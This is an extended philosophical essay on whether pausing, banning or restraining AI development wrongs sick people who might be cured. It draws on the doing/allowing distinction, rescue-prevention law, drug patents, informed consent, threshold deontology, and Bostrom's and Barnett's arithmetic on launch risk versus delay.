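In *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People From Being Saved*, Hanser (1999) counts stopping a rescue as one way of doing harm. The table applies his account and those of Foot, Quinn, Kamm and McMahan to a company that slows its own work, a ministry that stops funding a laboratory, a government that bans AI work, and officials who lock up a finished drug.

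| Account | Self-restraint | Withdrawn support | Ban | Withheld cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot | Allows harm, because the company leaves a disease to run its course | Allows harm, because the disease was already under way | Allows harm, because the government only removes a possible obstacle to the disease | Allows harm, for the same reason as a ban |
| Quinn | Allows harm if the company doesn't start the work, but cancelling it midway is an action | Does harm by cancelling a grant, but allows it by letting the grant lapse | Does harm, because passing and enforcing a ban are actions | Does harm, because ordering the doors locked is an action |
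| Kamm | Lets die, because patients lose only what the company's help would have given them | Lets die, so far as patients depended on the ministry's help | Does not merely let die, because patients lose the developers' help, not the government's | Depends on whether the officials or somebody else was providing the drug |
| McMahan | Allows harm, because the company has not finished the aid it was providing | Allows harm, because the ministry's aid needed further payments | Does harm if unfinished research counts as aid, because others were providing it | Allows harm if the officials provided the doses, because nobody has taken them yet, but otherwise does harm |
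| Hanser | Lets die | Prevents a rescue, but with its own money, so this is no worse than letting die | Prevents a rescue that uses other people's resources, which is worse than letting die | Prevents a rescue, and is worse than letting die if the doses belong to someone else |

On all these accounts, a company that doesn't start its next training run at most allows harm. Premise 3 is therefore true of self-restraint, apart from Quinn's difficulty about work already under way.

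Alan Donagan's test would make this difficulty worse. It asks how things would have turned out if the agent had left events alone, perhaps because she was asleep. Suppose a training run will start automatically at midnight unless an engineer cancels it. If she had been asleep, the run would have gone ahead and might have led to a cure, so on Donagan's test she does harm by cancelling it. But Bennett has a good counterexample, in which Henry feels a spasm that will jerk his hand onto an alarm button unless he controls it. On Donagan's test, Henry keeps the alarm silent by controlling the spasm, though he seems merely to refrain from setting it off. Likewise, a company that cancels its own run is refraining from using its own computers, even if a timer would have started the run.

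Doing good seems to have no special moral significance to match that of doing harm. If a lifeguard can either save a swimmer or let her colleague save him, it hardly matters which of them does it. MacAskill and Mogensen argue for this view, according to Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025) in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. A developer's reason to cure people therefore does not seem to gain weight from the fact that curing them is doing good, not just allowing it.

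Withdrawing support is also mostly a failure to aid, but public funding complicates this. The reader who defended regulation thought that people have no right to the results of scientists' work unless the public has already paid for it. If a ministry has funded a study of a new antibiotic, taxpayers can fairly demand to see the results, but not that the ministry pay for another study. So a ministry that stops funding a laboratory because it thinks the models are dangerous only fails to aid, but one that also orders the laboratory to destroy its findings comes closer to actively blocking aid.

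Premise 3 is hardest to defend for a ban. Of these accounts, only Foot's clearly treats a ban as allowing harm to the sick, but it also implausibly treats the enemy who pulls away the firefighter's net as only allowing harm. On Foot's account, developers also have a right against interference, which a ban may infringe whether or not it harms any patient.

Kamm's account shows most clearly why a ban differs from self-restraint. Her first property of letting die is that the victim loses only life that the agent's own help would have given him. If a man has a fatal lung disease, this property excuses a company that might have cured him but not a government that stops the company. The man does lose only what he would have gained through somebody else's efforts, as a regulator might point out, but those efforts were the company's. A willing company's help does not depend on the government's efforts,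 just as money the man had saved for his treatment would not.

The other property is missing too, because nobody needs to force the government to do anything for the man except leave the company alone. Kamm thinks every case of letting die has both properties, so on her account, if he dies because of the ban, the government does more than let him die. It doesn't follow that the government kills him as a poisoner would. Hanser's description, that it prevents him from being saved, fits better.

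Hanser usually treats preventing a rescue like letting someone die, which would help the government's case, but he makes an exception when the person who blocks the rescue doesn't own what the victim needs. A ban falls under this exception because the developers own or rent their computers. McMahan's account is harder to apply because he had existing protections in mind, such as nets and respirators, and unfinished research protects nobody yet. The research still needs further contributions, which McMahan counts towards letting die, but only when those contributions would come from the person who withdraws the aid.

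If a hospital had already bought the doses in the locked warehouse, the officials would be in the wrong on most of these accounts. If the state bought them, the officials can say that the state merely stopped giving away its own property, and McMahan's test supports them. That is a weak defence if the state has promised to treat these patients. A father who stops feeding his child is also only withholding what belongs to him, and nobody thinks that excuses him.

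Under many of the assumptions he tests, Bostrom recommends a delay that comes close to withholding a cure. He favours moving quickly to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly what people can, and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. A company that chose to pause would still be exercising self-restraint, but it would have a machine that might find cures within months, and the patients would know this. The general duty of rescue grows stronger as the rescue becomes easier and more likely to succeed, so the company would need to explain exactly what danger the pause was meant to remove.

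### Stopping a rescuer who endangers others

On the argument so far, a government that bans racing to build AI seems to breach a negative duty to the sick, even if a company that stops racing does not. But the rescue that the ban prevents is unusual because it may kill bystanders.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of Kamm's in which you are driving five healthy people to hospital for antivenom. A plague of poisonous snakes will reach the town in a few hours and kill everyone unprotected. You will arrive too late unless you drive over a healthy person blocking the road, which Kamm thinks you may not do. Now suppose a police officer sees what you are about to do and parks her car across the road. The person survives and your five passengers die.

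The officer surely acted rightly, even though she stopped someone from saving five people and, on Quinn's account, harmed those five. They can't complain that she kept them from the hospital, because they had no right to get there by having someone run over. So a patient's claim against others stopping her rescuer seems to cover only what the rescuer may permissibly do. If developers may not race, the government does not wrong the sick by stopping the race, and a ban on racing is no harder to justify to patients than a failure to help.

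Defenders of racing will say that this is circular, because the priority argument uses premise 3 to show that racing is wrong, yet premise 3 seems to apply to a ban only if racing is already wrong. We can avoid the circle by starting with the developer, whose alternative to racing is self-restraint. Nearly everyone agrees that self-restraint only fails to aid, so if the other premises are true, the developer should not race. We then ask whether the government may stop it, already knowing that the sick have no right to a rescue of this kind. To refute the argument, an opponent therefore has to show that the developer was entitled to race, and objecting that bans use force does not show this.

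This reasoning supports some bans much better than others. A speeding ambulance puts pedestrians at some risk, but McCarthy thinks that getting a critically injured person to hospital can justify that risk. If an officer stopped every ambulance that went slightly too fast, the families of patients who died would have a serious complaint. A ban on AI work whose risks were small enough to be worth taking would wrong the sick in the same way.

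Governments also don't know how dangerous AI development is. They are like an officer who sees a shape in the road at night and can't tell whether it is a man or a heap of coats. She may make the driver wait while somebody checks, but the check should be quick because his passengers are running out of time, and she has to let him go if the shape is only coats. On this view, a temporary pause to test dangerous systems is easier to defend than the open-ended treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

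The ban must also be no wider than the danger requires. The officer may stop you from driving over the man in the road, but she may not confiscate a bicycle that could have carried the antivenom around him. Amodei's proposed limit on models above certain levels of capability would leave such alternatives available. If a government also shut down harmless medical software, it would prevent rescues that endangered nobody, and premise 3 would be false for the patients who needed them.

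It might also make a difference if the people in danger agreed to the risk. Häggström thinks requiring everyone on Earth to consent to superintelligence would amount to a blanket prohibition, which he admits is a bit much. But he asks for consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. If developers got that consent, a government that stopped them would be much less like the officer who saves the man in the road.

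### What the law forbids

Most common-law countries treat failing to rescue someone very differently from stopping a rescue. They usually impose no general duty to rescue a stranger. A man who comes across a child drowning in a shallow pond can normally walk away without breaking the law, provided he has no special relationship with her and didn't cause the accident. But if he holds back somebody who is wading in to save her, he may have to pay for the harm that results.

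The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on civil wrongs, has two sections on preventing aid. Under section 326, a person is liable if he intentionally prevents someone else from giving aid needed to protect a third person from physical harm. Section 327 extends liability to a person who negligently prevents such aid when he knows, or has reason to know, that someone is giving it or is ready to give it.

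These rules fit Kamm's account well, since people may withhold their own help but may not block help from others. They also give the opponent of a pause a better legal analogy than the supporter allowed for. The gunman who stopped the surgeon could be liable to the patient's family, just as the factory is liable to the people it poisoned.

However, the rules protect only aid that somebody is giving or ready to give. They cover a pharmacist on her way to the warehouse with the keys, but not a laboratory that hopes to discover a drug in five years, because nobody could yet say that its work was necessary to save a particular patient. The law therefore supports a sharp line between withholding a finished cure and banning the search for one, partly for the practical reason that courts need to know who would have survived. A moral complaint doesn't have to meet that standard, so the parents of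 the diabetic child could still have one against the man who burned down the laboratory.

The closest American case is *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach*. A group representing terminally ill patients wanted access to drugs that had passed early safety trials but that the government had not yet approved. In 2007 a federal appeals court held that the patients had no constitutional right to them. The group had invoked the rule against preventing a rescue, and the court answered that nobody had shown that such drugs were safe, let alone necessary to save anyone's life.

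The ruling concerns what the US Constitution guarantees, so it doesn't show that officials treat dying patients well by keeping unproven drugs from them. In one respect, the patients had a stronger moral case than AI developers, because they mainly wanted to risk their own lives and many had little to lose. A government needs less justification to stop a company from risking other people's lives than to stop a dying patient from risking her own.

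In another respect, the patients' case was harder to make, because the particular drugs they were asking for might have harmed them. Someone waiting for AI to transform medicine can hope that doctors will test any new treatment properly before she takes it. But she has to justify the risk of building the AI system, and drug trials don't measure that risk.

### Drug patents

Governments already keep cures from people who need them when they enforce drug patents. A patent gives an inventor the sole right to sell a drug for a period of years, and many patients can't afford the price. The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that rich countries harm the world's poor by pressing poorer countries to enforce such patents. On his view, they do more than fail to be generous, because they block sales between manufacturers willing to charge much less and patients who could pay that lower price.

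If Pogge is right, a patent on an existing drug resembles the locked warehouse. The patient loses help that a third party was ready to give, so Kamm's first property doesn't excuse the government that enforces the patent. The inventor is also doing more than withholding his own work, which he could do by refusing to sell. The patent lets him call on the state to stop others from making the drug in their own factories with their own materials.

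The usual reply is that without patents the drug might never have existed. Companies spend a great deal on research because they expect to recover the money, so a patient who can't afford a patented drug is no worse off than if nobody had invented it, and she will be able to buy a cheap copy when the patent runs out. This is a serious argument for paying inventors somehow, but it is less convincing as a denial that the patent harms her, because the drug now exists and someone is willing to sell it to her. Pogge also thinks there is a better way to pay for research. He proposes that governments reward companies according to how much their drugs improve people's health, as long as the companies sell them cheaply.

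People who defend patents as a way of getting more cures in the long run accept that a government may sometimes block treatment for present patients for the sake of future ones. So they can't object to a ban on AI work merely because it delays help for people who are ill now. They have to argue that the ban's benefits are too small or uncertain to justify the delay.

Conversely, anyone who calls slowing AI murder because it stops treatments from being invented can hardly call it innocent to stop a factory from making a pill that would save someone's life tomorrow. An AI company that says it is racing to help the sick could at least promise to let other manufacturers copy any drugs its systems discover.

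## When the people at risk are also the people who might be cured

Unlike the man in Foot's gas example, most of the people AI endangers also stand to gain if it works. A 60-year-old woman might die in an AI catastrophe, but without AI she might die of heart disease that it might have cured. It is therefore less clear that she has the same complaint as he does.

Bostrom builds his case for superintelligence on this overlap. He compares creating it to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying on any given day. The operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds, he will have many more years in better health. Several other writers have compared creating superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a player who was in no danger picks up a gun. Bostrom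 argues that we are already in danger, like the patient, and that refusing to build superintelligence isn't safe because everyone alive today will otherwise die of something.

### How a 97% risk can raise life expectancy

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that without it, people have 40 more years to live on average, which is roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that if the launch succeeds, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400.

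Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. People then get 1,400 years with probability 1 − x and nothing otherwise, so launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Launching and not launching give people the same number of years on average when the risk of death is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Even at a 90% risk, launching would give them an average of 140 years instead of 40.

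This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The result also depends on valuing distant years as much as near ones. If people value each year 3% less than the year before, a rate that Bostrom uses in his later models, the limit in this simple comparison falls from 97% to about 44%.

Life expectancy may also be the wrong thing to maximise. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, even with $10,000 added. The flip leaves their life expectancy unchanged, so they must care more about the years they already expect than about the extra ones. Launching within a few years is still often the best option in his later models, which account for this preference.

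None of the models counts future generations, gives killing more weight than letting die, or accounts for whether anyone agreed to the risk. When Bostrom introduced the paper online, he warned that readers would need to consider other important factors before deciding which timeline was best. In the paper, he writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

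Häggström calls Bostrom's decision to consider only people alive today a kind of "deniability clause", and thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he leaves for later. This criticism is a little harsh, since it is useful to know how a gamble affects life expectancy even if that doesn't settle whether to take it. But anyone who cites the 97% as a risk developers are permitted to impose on us goes well beyond what the model shows.

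A reader of the paper illustrated this well. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected share of people who die, rather than the chance that everyone does. The model therefore also implies that it would be better to kill 97% of the population for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. If a lottery picked the survivors, everyone would have the same chance of surviving and a longer life expectancy than before. This is horrible, and the reader expected nearly everybody to think so.

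Bostrom answered that the model was never meant to show that such a risk was acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results were equally good. The reply is fair, but it relies on something like the distinction between doing and allowing harm, which his models leave out. It also doesn't help the company that launches the system, because the company is doing more than allowing progress to continue.

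### How closely AI resembles an operation

A surgeon may perform an operation with a high risk of death if the patient stands to gain from it, will die without it, has no safer treatment available and agrees to it. Bostrom's comparison suggests that AI meets at least some of these conditions.

If superintelligence offered 1,400 years of life, almost everyone would gain on average at any risk that developers would acknowledge. With smaller benefits, the same risk could leave some people better off on average and others worse off. If everyone stood to get 20 more years, someone with one year left would gain on average at any risk below 95%, but a child with 70 years left would gain only below 22%. At a risk of 50%, launching would raise the dying patient's life expectancy from one year to ten and a half and cut the child's from 70 years to 45. For the child, the launch would be much more like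 Foot's gas, because she would be bearing the risk mainly for other people's benefit.

Bostrom recognises that people who are old, sick or poor should, in their own interests, want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He also argues that a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should favour launching sooner. But being worse off strengthens a person's claim to help more clearly than their claim to have others put in danger. A poor patient may deserve a scarce drug more than a rich one does, but the hospital still may not make the drug if doing so sends fumes into the rich patient's room.

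No surgeon would perform a heart operation with a 10% death rate on a healthy ten-year-old just because she will probably have heart disease at 80. She can wait, and surgeons may have a much safer operation by the time she needs one. Ageing will eventually kill her, so in one sense her condition is already fatal, but the patient in Bostrom's comparison has only months to live. That is true of some people alive today but not of most.

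Waiting is also the most obvious safer option for everyone else, and Bostrom's second model is about how long to wait. He assumes that safety research lowers the risk each year while people go on dying at the present rate, which he sets at one in 40 a year. Suppose the risk is 10% now and falls by a tenth every year. Waiting a year would lower it by only one percentage point, but 2.5% of people would die in the meantime, so under the model it is best to launch immediately.

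If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting lowers it by five percentage points, which outweighs the lives lost by waiting. Under the formula, the best delay is then about nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to roughly 19%. If safety research makes no progress, waiting achieves nothing, and the best choice under the model is to launch immediately, even at a 95% risk.

There may also be other treatments. Bostrom grants that effective anti-ageing drugs, whether from specialised AI or ordinary medical research, could justify a much longer wait. If we became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, we could spend 50 years making superintelligence safer and face a lower risk of death than we would over a ten-year wait today. He thinks such drugs are more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away, but he doesn't estimate their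 probability. This is a serious gap in the comparison, because a surgeon should find out whether a safer treatment exists before recommending a dangerous one.

An AI launch also differs from an operation because its failure could kill everyone at once, leaving nobody to benefit from any lessons learned. When a bypass goes wrong, one patient dies, and the surgeon may learn something that helps the next.

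### Forcing a good bargain on someone who refuses it

Suppose the risk is low, and a man with advanced heart disease has far more to gain than to lose from superintelligence. He understands this and still doesn't want anyone to build it. If he were refusing bypass surgery, his doctors would have to accept his decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, doctors may not impose a substantial treatment on a competent adult who refuses it, even if it would benefit him and others. The best-known example is a Jehovah's Witness who turns down a blood transfusion for religious reasons and may die as a result. A patient may refuse even after agreeing several times.

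Quinn argued that people have no real say over their bodies if others may override it whenever the benefits are large enough. He was thinking mainly of benefits to other people, but the argument applies at least as well to benefits to the person overridden. If the heart patient's refusal counted only when his doctors agreed with it, the decision would be theirs. So a company would not be entitled to bet on superintelligence on everyone's behalf, even if it could prove that the bet was a good one for every person on Earth.

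People's refusal to accept the risk of superintelligence may still count even if, as a developer might argue, most of them don't understand the technology, because medicine protects some badly informed refusals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, and there is no time to convince him. Present medical practice still forbids his doctors to strap him to the bed and operate, though they may try to persuade him. A developer may likewise try to persuade people who object to superintelligence.

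An important difference is that a patient who refuses a bypass leaves others free to have one, while a person who vetoed superintelligence would be refusing it for everyone, since nobody can launch it only for those who want it. The usual rule about refusing treatment also has an exception when refusing would put other people in serious danger, and a supporter of faster AI might say that this is such a case.

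The exception fits someone with a dangerous infection who refuses to be treated or to stay away from others, because he is the source of the danger. The man who objects to superintelligence didn't cause anyone's heart disease. He is only refusing to let others risk his life to cure it, as the man in Foot's gas example might. Other patients may lose a great deal because he refuses, but that doesn't make him a threat to them.

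### What developers may presume

In an emergency, doctors operate on an unconscious stranger without his permission because they can't ask him. They presume that he would agree, since most people would and nothing suggests that he is an exception. Most of the people whom AI endangers, however, are conscious, so developers could ask them.

Some countries presume that people are willing to donate their organs after death unless they have said otherwise. Defenders of this policy point out that opting out is easy. Nobody could opt out of a world with superintelligence in it, so silence about AI can't count as agreement in the same way.

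Häggström doubts that most people think a high risk of death is worth taking for a much longer life. He imagines asking the average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He expects them to dismiss the question as crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Someone impressed by Bostrom's figures might reply that these people are confused about their own interests, but Häggström argues that overruling them on that ground would be paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects offering people radically longer lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

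Häggström is guessing about public opinion, and there is evidence that people are bad at guessing how others value their lives. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions for these patients consistently underestimated this reluctance. If people close to a patient make this mistake, an AI company is unlikely to know what risks the world's eight billion people would accept.

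If most people tell pollsters that they don't want superintelligence, developers can no longer presume that they would agree to it. But a favourable poll would not amount to consent. Someone who tells a pollster that AI will probably do more good than harm hasn't agreed to any particular launch, and may not know how dangerous its developers think it is. Similarly, even if a survey found that 80% of heart patients would want a bypass, a surgeon would still have to ask each patient before operating.

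### Whether a majority can agree for everyone

Doctors can ask each patient for consent because they usually treat patients one at a time. *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld 2006) identifies scale as one of the most prominent differences between medicine and other technology. Hansson goes further, arguing that if everyone affected by a large project had a veto, a single objector could stop almost any railway or dam. But if people have no veto, he thinks we shouldn't call the arrangement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (quoted in Häggström).

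Hansson also thinks that asking for consent focuses too much on whether people will accept a finished proposal, and that they should help decide what the proposals are. This matters for AI because a vote between launching superintelligence now and never having it would give no option to people who want it later, when it is safer.

Häggström avoids the veto by requiring consent from a solid majority of the world's population. In 2025 he wrote that democratic consent would take voters who were well informed about the risks of AI and elections in which those risks were a central issue, and that we had neither. He added that even AI that kills nobody is likely to cause havoc in the labour market, so its builders would still need democratic permission.

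Häggström is therefore shocked that Bostrom's paper contains "not a word about consent", and he takes the omission as a sign of an elitist attitude. The omission does weaken the paper's central comparison, because we approve of risky surgery largely on the understanding that the patient has agreed to it. The charge of elitism is less convincing, because Bostrom says he isn't recommending a policy.

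But it isn't clear that a majority can agree to a risk on behalf of people who object. Nine patients on a ward can't vote to operate on the tenth against her will. Yet voters and their representatives often make decisions about risks that everyone has to share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a change in traffic rules can greatly affect the number of accidents, and nobody thinks every citizen has to agree to such a change first.

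These examples are compatible if we distinguish waiving someone's right from deciding fairly what to do when people disagree. Only the tenth patient can waive his right not to be cut open. A vote on traffic rules doesn't waive anybody's rights, but the roads need one set of rules, and a vote gives everyone an equal say in choosing them. A person who loses the vote can still object that the rules put him in danger. The majority then owes him a better answer than the result of the vote, such as that the danger is small and he benefits from the roads too.

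That answer is much harder to give about superintelligence. In medicine, individual consent matters more the riskier, more consequential or more controversial a treatment is, and when the doctor has a conflict of interest and no supervision. Superintelligence raises nearly all of these concerns, while a new speed limit raises few. Voters can also change a speed limit that proves dangerous, and a patient can withdraw from a drug trial, but nobody could withdraw from a launch that had already gone wrong.

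Even a large majority in one country would not be enough. American voters can accept risks for the United States, but they have no authority to accept them for people in Kenya, who would be in just as much danger. No existing institution could hold the worldwide vote that Häggström's proposal seems to need.

Patients can agree to take an experimental drug whose side effects are still unknown, as long as their doctors don't hide what they do know. By the same standard, people could agree to a risk from AI even though nobody knows how large it is, but developers would first have to tell them about every worrying test result.

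### Who speaks for children

Children can't vote, and younger ones can't understand the choice. In medicine, parents usually decide for their children. They may agree to a dangerous operation if their daughter will die without it, but they may not volunteer a healthy daughter for one so that her grandparents can live longer. If parents decide for their children about AI, they should therefore consider whether the risk is worth taking for the children's own sake. A healthy child usually has the most years to lose and is harmed least by waiting for cures.

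Bostrom points out that people also care about others. A grandmother might want a slower AI launch for her grandchildren's sake, while her son might want a faster one to help her. Bostrom suggests that these concerns roughly cancel out. They may if we are adding up what people want, but not if we are asking what each person may agree to. The son can accept a risk to his own life for his mother's sake, but not a risk to his baby daughter's.

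### People who did not agree to wait

Delay also has victims who never agreed to it. A woman with motor neurone disease who might live if AI produced a cure within two years could ask why developers should need eight billion people's permission to go ahead, but not hers to stop.

Part of the answer is that we need people's permission to do things to them, but not usually to stop helping them. A surgeon doesn't have to ask everyone on her waiting list before she retires. Wanting something badly doesn't create a right to it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient who demands the next available organ and refuses to wait in line. He is making a decision about his own life, but the organ should still go to someone ahead of him. The woman has a stronger complaint against a ban, but the government could answer that her rescuers were endangering others who hadn't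 agreed.

The woman can agree to a great deal on her own behalf. Someone whose only hope is a drug with dreadful side effects can surely agree to take it, even if some people think that a desperate patient can't consent freely because she has no decent alternative. We should take this woman just as seriously if she says that she would accept a 50% risk of death from AI. However, her agreement covers only her own life. She may choose an operation with an even chance of killing her, but not if it has the same chance of killing everyone in the hospital.

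She has a better complaint about who makes the decision. Bostrom suggests that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they may always have reason to wait a little longer. By the time they are old, younger people with their own reasons for delay will have replaced them, so a pause meant to be temporary could last for ever. This is a good reason to include the dying among those who decide how long a pause should last, though it doesn't give them a right to have superintelligence launched. A government that wants two more years ought to be able to tell this woman what it expects to learn in that time.

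## When saving many lives could justify imposing the risk

Premise 4 of the priority argument is that the benefits of racing are not large enough to override the duty not to endanger people. The argument would not need this premise if the duty were absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* notes that Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Someone who held the duty that strictly would forbid racing even if it were the only way to cure every disease.

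Most defenders of negative duties are less strict. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, compares two people who could each save lives by killing someone innocent. Janik discovers that nuclear devices are about to kill everyone from Washington to Boston. He can stop them only with a detonator inside an innocent bystander, who will die if Janik removes it. Leona is a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy man for his organs. Moderates think that Janik may kill the bystander but Leona may not kill the healthy man. They must therefore believe that killing becomes permissible at some threshold between saving five lives and saving many millions.

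The AI case differs importantly from Janik's because a catastrophe follows if Janik respects the bystander's rights, whereas a developer that respects everyone's right not to be endangered avoids contributing to one. People go on dying of familiar diseases, though, and those deaths are no less bad for being familiar. However, *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander 2000) describes a version of the moderate view on which good consequences override a duty more easily when they avert something horrible than when they merely make people quite well off. Curing a child's leukaemia averts something horrible. Extending everyone's life to 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's simplest model, would do that too, but it would also make people better off than anyone has ever been, and on this view that part of the benefit may count for less.

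### The charge that any threshold is arbitrary

Alexander's main objection is that any choice of threshold is arbitrary. If we may torture an innocent person to save 1,000 lives, why not to save 900, or why not require 2,000? Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, raises a similar objection to the proposal that people may act whenever the chance of breaching a duty is below some fixed level.

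Alexander also points out that a threshold can create perverse incentives. Suppose we may kill one innocent person to save 1,000, but only 999 are in danger. Someone could endanger one more person and then be permitted to kill the innocent person to save all 1,000. Similarly, an AI company could abandon its ordinary drug research so that more patients depended on its most dangerous model. A moderate can reply that people endangered in order to reach the threshold do not count towards it. This reply is sensible, but it adds another rule to a theory that Alexander already considers ad hoc.

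Michael Moore, whose view Alexander was attacking, offers a better reply in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018). He argues that the more stringent obligation takes priority on both sides of the threshold. The duty not to kill an innocent person overrides the duty to save two others, but the duty to save a city is more stringent still and overrides the duty not to kill. The threshold is just the point at which the two duties are equally stringent. Moore accepts that he still has to explain what makes an obligation stringent without assuming the answer.

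A moderate may also not need an exact number. A passer-by must ruin her shoes to save a drowning child but need not give up both her legs. Nobody can say exactly where between these sacrifices the duty ends, but we still think she has a duty to rescue the child. Between the clear cases there may even be a range in which either choice is permissible. If Janik could save 300 people by killing the bystander, many of us would not blame him for either choice.

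For AI, the kind of threshold matters more than its exact position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a fixed threshold from a sliding one, which rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so that it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. If the threshold were fixed at 1,000 lives, the benefits of racing would pass it within minutes at Bostrom's daily death rate, provided AI could prevent most of those deaths. On the usual account, we would then just compare the consequences, and the duty not to endanger people would have no extra weight even though everyone alive would be in danger. A defender of the priority argument therefore needs a sliding threshold, so that endangering eight billion people requires a much stronger justification than endangering one.

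One difficulty with a sliding threshold is that it may lead to the same verdicts as a kind of consequentialism that gives extra weight to harms the agent does. Alexander complains that moderates treat victims as "expendable resources" once enough is at stake. Johnson replies that the duty still applies beyond the threshold, and that our feelings show this. She compares a rich woman who saves 10,000 people by giving away a million dollars with Janik, who kills one person to save 10,001, so that each saves 10,000 lives on balance. We would admire the woman for acting with pride and enthusiasm, but we would worry about Janik if he did. Johnson thinks Janik should feel remorse even if he did the right thing, and that he often ought to make reparations.

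If she is right, a developer that passed the threshold would still owe something to the people it had endangered. If everything went well, it could start by making sure they could afford the cures. It also should not be excited about the race.

### How long a delay would be worth accepting

Rough arithmetic shows how much depends on the threshold. The model below is only an illustration, and none of the writers discussed here proposed it.

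Let r be the amount by which a delay cuts the chance that AI kills everyone, and let N be the number of people alive. On average, the delay prevents r × N deaths from AI. Let D be the number of people who die each year, s the share of those deaths that earlier AI would have prevented, and T the length of the delay in years. The delay then costs s × D × T lives. Finally, let k be how much more a death one causes counts than a death one allows. Delay is the better choice if

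k × r × N > s × D × T.

With a world population of 8.2 billion, cutting the risk that AI kills everyone by one percentage point, say from 5% to 4%, saves 82 million lives on average. About 62 million people die each year, so if earlier AI would have prevented every death, each year of delay allows 62 million deaths. A consequentialist, for whom k is 1, should accept a delay of up to 82/62 years, or about 1.3 years, in return for that cut. Someone who thinks causing a death is ten times as hard to justify as allowing one should accept up to 13 years.

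| Cut in the risk (r) | Share of deaths AI would prevent (s) | Longest delay if k = 1 | Longest delay if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | All | 7 weeks | 1.3 years |
| 0.1 points | A quarter | 6 months | 5.3 years |
| 1 point | All | 1.3 years | 13 years |
| 1 point | A quarter | 5.3 years | 53 years |
| 5 points | All | 6.6 years | 66 years |

Each figure is the longest delay worth accepting for a given cut in the risk. If two years of safety research would achieve the whole cut, there is no reason to wait 53 years. A more useful question is whether one more year would cut the risk enough to justify the delay. If AI would prevent every death, that year must cut the risk by at least 0.76 percentage points when k is 1, but by only 0.076 points when k is 10.

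The same method applies to Anthropic's six-week delay. If the delay postponed every future cure by six weeks and k were 1, it would need to cut the risk by about 0.09 percentage points to be worthwhile. If k were 10, a cut of about 0.009 percentage points would be enough. A single company's delay would postpone cures by much less than six weeks, but it might also reduce the risk less.

Nobody knows the value of r, and it could be negative. A badly designed pause might let a less careful developer take the lead. It would also leave people exposed for longer to dangers that AI might help prevent, some of which Bostrom expects to grow as other technologies advance. Because small risks add up, r has to cover the whole course of development, not just the next release.

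Our judgements about cases put only loose limits on k. If we agree with Foot that a hospital may not make a gas that saves five patients but kills one, k must be above 5. If we think Janik may kill one person to save 10,001, k must be below about 10,000. A value of 10 is therefore close to the bottom of a wide range. If k were 1,000, even reducing the risk by one in 10,000 would justify a delay of up to 13 years.

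The extra weight also depends on who is deciding. It applies to a developer because the developer would be imposing the risk itself. A government that has done nothing to encourage the race has a positive duty both to protect people from the risk and to provide cures, so it has less reason to set k above 1. It might reasonably accept a much shorter delay than a conscientious developer would choose.

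The model counts lives, not years of life. This makes little difference if AI would let everyone live for centuries, because people who die waiting and people who die in a catastrophe would lose about the same number of years. It matters more if the cures are ordinary. If a typical cured patient gained ten years and a typical catastrophe victim lost 40, counting years would make each limit in the table four times as long.

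The model also leaves out future people. If extinction would prevent billions of good lives, we have a strong reason to accept a longer delay. Barnett is not persuaded by such arguments, partly because the AI systems that replaced us might have valuable lives of their own. The priority argument does not depend on resolving this dispute.

### Barnett's figures for a ten-year pause

In an online debate, Barnett used similar arithmetic to argue against a pause. He supposed that AI had a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would cut this to 1%, which he considered optimistic. He expected annual deaths to rise from about 63 million to 74 million by 2035 and took 68 million as a typical figure. He concluded that if AI could have saved all these people, the pause would kill around 680 million, more than the two world wars, the Mongol conquests and three of the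 deadliest wars in Chinese history combined.

Cutting the risk by one percentage point saves only 82 million people on average, so on Barnett's assumptions the pause leads to about eight times as many deaths as it prevents. His arithmetic is sound, and it should trouble anyone who supports a long pause merely because the possible catastrophe is so large. But he gives equal weight to a death from disease during the pause and a death caused by AI, which is inconsistent with premise 1. If k is more than about 8.3, the pause is worthwhile on his figures. If earlier AI would have prevented only a quarter of the deaths, k needs to be only a little over 2.

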